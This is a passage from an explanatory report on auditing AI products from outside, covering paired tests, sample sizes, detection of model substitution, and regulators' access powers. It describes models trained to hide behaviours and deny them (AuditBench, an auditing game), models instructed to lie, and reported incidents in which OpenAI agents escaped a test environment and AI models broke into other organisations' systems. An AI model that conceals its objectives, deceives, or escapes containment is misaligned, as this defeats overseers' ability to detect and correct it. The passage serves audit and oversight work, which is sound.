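A product's responses may depend on stored information about the user, so the accounts matter as much as the inputs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) created 11 new accounts to test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They turned off memory and other personalisation, began each run in an empty browser profile, and opened a new chat for every question. They spread the five runs of each question across several accounts so that one odd account could not distort the result.

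Random order protects against changes during the test. If the auditor sends all the younger faces on Monday and all the older ones on Tuesday, an advertising campaign that starts on Tuesday will look like age discrimination. It is better for the auditor to toss a coin to decide which photo in each pair goes first, and to send the two close together. Wang and colleagues submitted each question to all the systems within seconds. Such care is necessary because providers often update their models without announcing it, so even a named model is "a moving target", according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

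The auditor also has to repeat the test, because the same question can get different answers. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. The probabilities themselves also fluctuate, partly because a provider processes many users' requests together and may send successive requests to different machines (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

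### Controls and planted facts

A control is a comparison whose result the auditor already knows. The simplest is to send the same photo twice, labelled once as the younger version and once as the older. The app should show the advert equally often for both. If the rates differ by much more than chance allows, the set-up has a fault, such as different settings on the two groups of accounts. A control can also check that the test can find a difference. Accounts that already pay for the app should never see the advert, and a test that misses this difference would be useless for finding subtler ones.

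To test whether a product remembers or shares information, the auditor can plant made-up facts and see whether they resurface. Suppose the auditor tells the caption writer about a parrot called Quorvit. In a new session, the auditor asks it to caption a picture of a pet, and the caption mentions Quorvit. No model would guess that name, so a single appearance is strong evidence that the provider kept the information. An ordinary fact is much weaker evidence because a model may guess it, as the control in the audit of browser assistants showed.

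An auditor can use different made-up names to find out which route the information took. The auditor could type one name into the caption box, put a second on a sign in the photo and hide a third in the photo's file data. If only the name on the sign comes back, the app reads text in pictures and keeps it. A second account that never received any of the names serves as a control. The auditor can also plant a name in one account and ask about it from another on the same phone, to learn whether the provider links the accounts.

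The same idea works with an email address created for one service. If an advertiser the auditor has never dealt with writes to that address, the service probably shared the address or lost it in a data breach. The provider may have stored a planted fact even if it never resurfaces.

### How many queries a test needs

Suppose the caption writer mentions the user's likely age in 1% of captions. If p is the rate, the chance of seeing at least one mention in n captions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 captions, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the auditor would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need 299 captions, or 2,995 if the behaviour appeared only once in 1,000 captions.

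The same formula shows that if a behaviour has not appeared in n queries, an auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 captions without a mention of age, the rate is probably below 1%, but an app that writes a million captions a day could still mention age in thousands of them. The bound applies only to queries like those in the test, so 300 captions for holiday photos reveal little about passport photos.

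Comparing two rates takes more queries than finding one example. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. If the app shows the advert to 30% of younger faces and 40% of older ones, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 queries per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

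| Rates to tell apart | Queries per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | about 90 |
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,370 |

A paired test can get more out of the same queries. Suppose the auditor sends 350 pairs of photos, each of a different person, with these results:

| | Younger version got the advert | Younger version did not |
|---|---|---|
| Older version got the advert | 80 | 60 |
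| Older version did not | 25 | 185 |

The older versions got the advert 140 times (40%) and the younger versions 105 times (30%). Only the 85 pairs in which the two versions had different results are evidence of whether age matters. In 60 of these pairs only the older version got the advert, and in 25 only the younger version did. If age made no difference, the pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

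The app has therefore almost certainly treated the two groups differently, but the auditor claimed that the rates differ by more than five points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.9 to 15.1 points, so the true gap could be just within that limit. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Audit Me If You Can* that auditors declare a breach only if the whole interval lies beyond the limit. By that standard, this auditor needs a few more pairs to show a breach.

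Repeating the same question adds less information than asking new ones because the answers tend to agree. If the auditor had used 35 faces ten times each, the effective number of observations would have been n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of queries, m is the number of queries per face, and r is the correlation between results for the same face. With a correlation of 0.5, the 350 queries would have given about as much information as 64 independent ones.

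Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 attributes at the 5% level will find one "significant" difference on average even if the app treats everyone alike, and has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The auditor can divide the 5% by 20 and test each attribute at the 0.25% level, which raises the queries needed per group in the advert example from about 350 to about 670. Alternatively, the auditor can use the 20 comparisons as a screen and repeat the test with new photos for any attribute that stands out. Wang and colleagues had 63 combinations of system and benchmark, enough to expect about three false alarms, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results they reported.

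### What a model can do and what a product does

To find out whether a model has an ability, the auditor should try to get the best possible performance from it. For the filter app's caption model, this could mean asking directly for the age of the person in the photo, giving a few examples with correct answers, letting the model reason at length, and rewording the question when it refuses. Refusals can hide an ability, as GPT-4o-Audio's may have done in the voice tests.

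An auditor who tries many prompts can mistake luck for a capability. If 20 prompts all do no better than a coin toss at sorting people into over and under 40, the highest score among them on 100 photos will still average about 59%. The auditor should choose the best prompt on one set of photos and report its score on another. That score also has to beat the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common age group.

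This kind of test can show that a model has an ability, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar distinction between auditing and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a system's worst behaviour. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate that, the auditor has to ask the kinds of questions ordinary users ask, with the app's default settings.

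Many researchers skip the app and test through the API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests directly to a model. Testing this way is faster and cheaper, but the results may not apply to the product. In the study by Wang and colleagues, answers to identical questions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the chat page. The API's answers were also more consistent between runs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

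The researchers tried to close the gap by adding published versions of the products' hidden instructions to their API requests and by changing the settings for randomness and reasoning. Neither reliably reproduced the chat page's behaviour. They could not be certain that the API and the chat page used exactly the same model, since providers do not normally reveal this. According to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), it is still largely untested whether the two give meaningfully different answers to the same health questions. An API test is therefore a reasonable way to look for an ability, but a claim about what a product does to its users requires testing the product itself.

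Harvey and colleagues probed Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, using only the access any customer has. They used documented features of several English dialects to generate prompts that were meant to have the same meaning. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse. By measuring answer quality, the researchers found a difference in users' experience that a search for offensive words would have missed.

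A paired test reveals a difference in treatment but not its cause. If the filter app shows more adverts when given an older face, its server may be estimating age, or the advertising system may have learned to respond to grey hair without computing an age. Either could be a reason to question the provider, but only an age estimate would be the undisclosed inference the user suspected.

### Is the declared model the one answering?

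*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider covertly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Providers usually do this to save money, since large models are expensive to run. Substitution also undermines other audits, because testing the declared model's abilities reveals little about the model that actually answers.

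Tests for substitution look for statistical differences between the suspect service's answers and those of a trusted copy of the model. An influential early test, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), gave both sources the same 25 prompts, collected about ten answers per prompt from each, and compared the answers position by position. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 8. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8, whereas it would be about zero if both used the same model. To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups score at least 8.

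In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Some differed as much as a different model would have. The test does not show why a service differs, because a provider that had watermarked its text or made an error in its settings would also fail.

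Later tests made regular monitoring affordable. Chauvin and colleagues used the probabilities that some APIs return along with each word. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one word-piece in reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

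Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids this problem by finding inputs on which two possible next words are tied for most likely. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, which the auditor can detect from the output words alone. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

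These methods can show that a service has changed, but not which model it now uses. Fingerprinting tries to identify the model by comparing the service's replies with those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The study found 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested 24 models offered by three of them. Eleven failed the fingerprinting test. Two services' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. On a set of medical exam questions, the three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, while the official version scored 84%.

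The researchers also ran the tests on services they had built themselves, so they knew the correct answers:

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Comparison of outputs, from Gao and colleagues | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain 11 failures. But Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence, not proof. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a service is honest either, since it may use a different model the next day.

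*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a model's fingerprint from facts that the model barely knows. All good models know the height of Everest, and a model asked about a very obscure fact may give a different answer each time, so neither kind of question helps identify a model. The fingerprint uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while others answer differently. A repeated error is as useful as a correct answer because the test measures whether the deployed model agrees with the trusted copy.

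For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers found 224 such questions. When they asked the official model again, 1.3% of its answers, about 3 of the 224, differed from its earlier ones. The true rate could be higher because 3 is a small number, so the method uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. An honest service's answers should then differ on no more than about ten questions, allowing for some chance variation. One reseller's version differed on 13.4%, or about 30, which is far too many. Another's differed on 5.4%, or about 12, and passed.

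Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17–19%. A later round with new questions produced no false alarms in 28 checks, which lowers the limit for both rounds combined to about 7%. In a field test of 28 models on six resellers' platforms, 7 failed, 6 of them Claude models. Fang and colleagues note that establishing the cause of these failures would need further evidence.

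Honest providers also vary their settings, which makes all these tests harder. They may add hidden instructions, change the amount of randomness or discourage repetition, and each choice changes the text. Fang and colleagues ran the test from Gao and colleagues on honest services with these variations, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that when the same test was loosened enough to accept honest variation, it could no longer detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model. The low false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured probably holds only when the auditor knows the provider's settings.

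API-TAIL scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few that are very surprising. The method adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

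In one realistic case, the method never detected that 10% of answers came from the previous version of the same model, served by the developer's own platform. The test used a provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 word-pieces. The method also requires the auditor to run the claimed model, so it can't test services that claim to use Claude or GPT, whose weights are private.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

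An auditor's error rates matter as much as those of any single test. To measure them, researchers can plant flaws in a system and see what the auditor finds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor.

They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using data from a large trial of the 1990s. They then made three flawed copies of each, which gave 32 models in all. Each copy had one of three flaws:

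- It underestimated the risk for a particular group, such as older patients with a certain symptom.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that a dangerous symptom appeared protective.
- It added a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones were flawed. It could send the model invented patients and see its predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its reports before the audits began, and a program applied them.

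GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on any one model always agreed, so by the formula for repeated queries the 72 runs count as only 24 observations. The confidence interval is therefore wide, from 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The false alarms were much worse. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so anyone who treated a reported problem as a sign of a flaw would have wrongly suspected the model in nearly all of those runs. Across all the runs, the program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

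In 63% of the failed reports, the reported effect existed but was too small to pass, typically changing the odds of death or disability by about 16%. In another 12%, the effect held for only some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something that the program could not find in the model.

The order of the reports helped on the flawed models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but not on the clean models, where the first item was usually not a real problem. A sensible approach is therefore to have such an auditor propose problems and a separate program check each one before a person reads the list.

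The researchers wrote a short script to look for these three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The script had an unfair advantage because the researchers knew what they had planted, but GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, without saying that anyone had planted them. The study therefore does not show how well the model would find an unexpected kind of flaw, which an auditor looking for hidden capabilities would often need to do. Chatbots are also likely to be harder to audit than clinical models, because a chatbot's answers vary while a clinical model gives the same prediction every time.

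### Getting more from each query

Query limits make products slow to test. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in any three hours, to respect the providers' limits and avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, the 700 queries for the advert test would take about 14 hours.

One way to save queries is to choose each one in light of the previous answers. The method of Hartmann and colleagues, called BAFA, measures whether a model works equally well for two groups. For a hate-speech filter, for example, it compares how reliably the filter gives hateful comments higher scores than harmless ones when the comments are about different groups. It works as follows:

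1. Send the filter a small, balanced set of comments and record its scores.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce these scores. Make the gap between the groups as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. Treat the range between the two gaps as the remaining uncertainty.
4. Send the filter the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeat until the range is narrow enough.

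Comments on which the stand-ins already agree would do little to narrow the range, so the method doesn't waste queries on them. Hartmann and colleagues compared it with random sampling balanced across groups, on a hate-speech filter they had deliberately biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The gap is a difference between two scores that run from 0 to 1:

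| System | Error allowed in the gap | Queries with BAFA | Queries with balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

At 150 queries every three hours, the stricter audit of GPT-4.1-mini would take about 7 hours with BAFA and 35 hours with random sampling. BAFA saves little when a rough answer is enough. In the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, it was less accurate than random sampling, probably because the stand-ins were so unlike the model. For the same reason, its uncertainty range was not guaranteed to contain the true value in that test.

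BAFA also uses more computing power to save queries, since it has to retrain the stand-ins after every round. That may be worthwhile for auditors who can't get inside a model, because Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that more queries and computing power improved estimates of such gaps more than deeper access did. But the method needs many examples with known correct answers, about 50,000 in each of these tests, and few auditors have that many for a question such as who sees an advert. Its queries are also deliberately unrepresentative, so the auditor can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a problem.

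## What does outside testing miss, and who can demand deeper access?

Testing a product from an ordinary account shows how it responds to the auditor's questions. It can't rule out behaviour that those questions don't trigger, records the provider doesn't disclose, or functions that are switched off during the test. Checking for these requires access that only the provider can give, and providers seldom give much unless someone can compel them.

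### Four gaps

Suppose the filter app's caption writer mentions a person's age only when the photo contains a birthday cake. An auditor who sends only holiday photos will miss this, no matter how many they send.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of questions matters. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked, then had an AI agent try to identify each copy's behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from a standard set of test conversations, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. The standard conversations were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so they worked better for finding some behaviours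 than others.

A paired test also misses any inference that the provider stores but never acts on. In the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, so an auditor could request a copy for a test account. But *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with many parts, notes that weak enforcement makes such data hard to obtain. The auditor also cannot check that the copy is complete.

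A function that is off during a test may turn on a week later. Inspecting the app can sometimes reveal a hidden function that runs on the phone, but not one that runs on a server. To catch a server-side function, an outsider can only repeat the test over time and from several places.

A provider could treat an auditor differently from an ordinary user, so auditors should run some tests unannounced and from ordinary accounts.

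### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't examine an AI system rigorously if they can only ask it questions and read its answers. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal might come from either. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those answers.

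One argument for white-box access concerns chatbots that pander to users' politics. To show that a chatbot doesn't do this, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier on the model's activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it.

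The same test would suit the filter app's caption model, with younger and older faces in place of liberals and conservatives. But a classifier may fail because it is too simple, as Terhörst and colleagues acknowledged about their faceprint tests. Its success would show a latent capability, which the app may not use.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as documents and data. For finding hidden capabilities in products, this is often more useful than access to the model's weights. A stored age estimate is a database entry and a feature flag is a server setting, so an auditor wouldn't find either by studying the weights. The Canadian commissioners found the mall visitors' faceprints in Mappedin's database, and GM stated its purpose for tracking location in its privacy assessments.

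Cen and Alur take a more modest position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence about the system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### Trading access against queries

Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They simulated an auditor with a "probe", a neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied three resources together: how deeply the probe could access the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

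| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the probe | Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Spot when a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | Tell lies from honest replies |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
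| Range of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

Queries and computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees those outputs.

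Detecting manipulated answers depended on how much access the probe had to the classifier. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how reliably it ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Adding the number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, so detection was better than chance but unreliable. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and mainly when the probe had access to the classifier's internals.

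Lie detection fell in between. The probe read replies from models that had received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for part of the missing access:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

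The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying knowledge when the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lying.

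Some researchers conclude that a company unwilling to open up its model could bargain with an auditor by offering more queries or computing power instead. That seems sensible when auditing for fairness gaps, but queries can't replace access when the company's honesty is in doubt.

The study has two relevant limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and artificial data, and the researchers trained the probes on models for which they knew the right answers. They also did not test access to documents or logs, although they say their method could include them. An auditor looking for a stored inference needs documents and logs more than anything the study varied.

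### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran an "auditing game" in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team limited to API access did not.

This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but the experiment was small, and one team may have been better at the task. The successful team also had two extra kinds of access, and most of its advantage may have come from the training data, which can describe or demonstrate the behaviour that the auditors are looking for.

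AuditBench, a larger test, suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models and 13 sets of tools. Their agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many prompts for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
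| Chat, plus the white-box "honesty steering" tool | 22.3% |

Two other tools that used a second model to write the prompts also scored above 50%. The white-box tools, which read or adjust the model's activations, helped most on the easier models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering performed worst among the white-box tools.

Several differences could reconcile the two results. The white-box tools in AuditBench did not include the training data. The agent often failed to use what a tool found, so human experts might have got more out of the same tools. Some of the "black-box" tools also gave the agent more access than a customer on a chat page has, letting it write the opening of the model's reply or drop the chat format. Even the best tools lost most of their advantage on the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger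 training against confessing.

Black-box access is insufficient for some audits but not others. If a behaviour appears in a model's answers, varied questions can find it better than today's tools for inspecting the model's internals. Deeper access is hard to replace when the auditor has to check that the answers are genuine. Auditors can't find out what a company has stored about its users by questioning the model or examining its weights.

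### Why providers resist

Providers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor with a copy of the weights would save enormous expense, and criminals could use the model without its safeguards. Even the access that paying customers get can leak secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research that used it to extract training data and train rival models. Brundage and colleagues add that companies may worry about information passing between them through a shared auditor.

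The privacy argument against deeper access is strongest for audits of hidden inferences. The records that would show whether a company guesses its users' ages are personal data, and the users did not agree to let an auditor read them. The auditor can partly avoid this problem by opening test accounts and asking the company for everything it holds about them.

Other industries have found ways to protect secrets during an inspection. Casper and colleagues describe three that would suit AI:

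- The auditor's programs run on the provider's servers, so the weights never leave them. The auditor can write and test the programs on a mock version of the model first.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

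These arrangements would reduce the risk of leaks without removing it, but a provider already accepts a similar risk with its own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

For now, companies largely set the terms of outside access, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers'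 report. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers a narrow set of events, such as deaths and injuries caused by a model outside an evaluation.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the broadest power to inspect a model. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, order changes, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

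The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what access can include: an API, the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would track its evaluators, which serves the same purpose as an unannounced test. It may appoint independent experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential and declare their interests, and the provider can object to a particular expert.

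The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions were about copyright, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

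OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of this coverage mentions an order for access to a model. Staffing may limit how many models the Commission can examine, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

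The European Commission's powers under Article 92 of the EU AI Act are poorly suited to most hidden capabilities in consumer products. The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. An undisclosed age estimate in a photo app is unlikely to justify such an evaluation.

The Act's market-surveillance rules cover finished products. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, authorities can obtain the training, validation and test data, and in limited circumstances the source code. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that this normally does not let them give the model new inputs and observe its answers, which any customer could do. Authorities also have general product-safety powers under a 2019 EU regulation to buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. These powers would suit an app or smart glasses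 better than a model on a server.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, authorities have few high-risk duties to enforce, and even after that, many consumer features will not count as high-risk.

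The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system whose provider also made the general-purpose model underneath it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A chatbot from a company that trains its own models would come under the AI Office, while the filter app, which uses another company's caption model, would come under a national authority. As of March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority to contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

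Anyone can complain to the AI Office about the systems it supervises. Its confidential whistleblower channel could be more useful here, because an employee may know about a stored inference that no outside test would find.

### Data access for researchers, and the FTC's demands

Most laws give access only to regulators. *Rule of Thumb* calls Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act a rare exception. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, and study risks to society such as threats to fundamental rights or to children. This procedure has operated since October 2025. A separate provision covers data already public on the platform.

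The article would help a researcher find out what a large social network infers about its users, but not what a small photo app infers. In December 2025 the Commission enforced it by fining the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission has also applied the same law to AI products, using its own powers. In May 2024 it legally required Microsoft to hand over internal documents and data about the risks of generative AI features in Bing, including Copilot.

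The FTC can compel companies to provide information in two main ways. When it investigates a company, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. If the company refuses, the agency may have to go to court, as it did with OkCupid. The FTC can also order companies in an industry to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law.

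It used the second power on AI products in September 2025, when it sent orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's developer. Among other things, it asked how they use or share personal information from users' conversations. A provider's sworn answer could reveal an undisclosed inference that outside testing would not detect. The answers are confidential, though, and the public normally learns of them only through a later report or lawsuit.

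### The legal risk to researchers

A researcher without a regulator's powers has to rely on ordinary access, which the provider can take away. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Providers' terms often forbid automated queries and accounts under invented names, which careful black-box tests may need. They also often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which a search for latent capabilities may need.

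In a well-known example, researchers at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the adverts they saw. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing users' privacy and its obligations under an FTC order. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent research of this kind. Privacy can be a legitimate reason to restrict access, but companies can also use it as a pretext.

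The danger of criminal prosecution for outside testers in the United States is smaller than it once seemed. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the main anti-hacking law, in a case about researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination using false profiles. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research. Neither decision stops a company from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

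In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered whether researchers studying bias and other harmful output from generative AI should be exempt from the ban on breaking digital locks. It recommended against an exemption, partly because the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' terms and not from the ban.

Researchers have therefore asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules on protecting users and reporting flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, because losing an account can end a study even without a lawsuit. Several AI companies already make a similar promise to people who report security holes, but it usually doesn't cover reports that a product makes unwelcome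 inferences about users.

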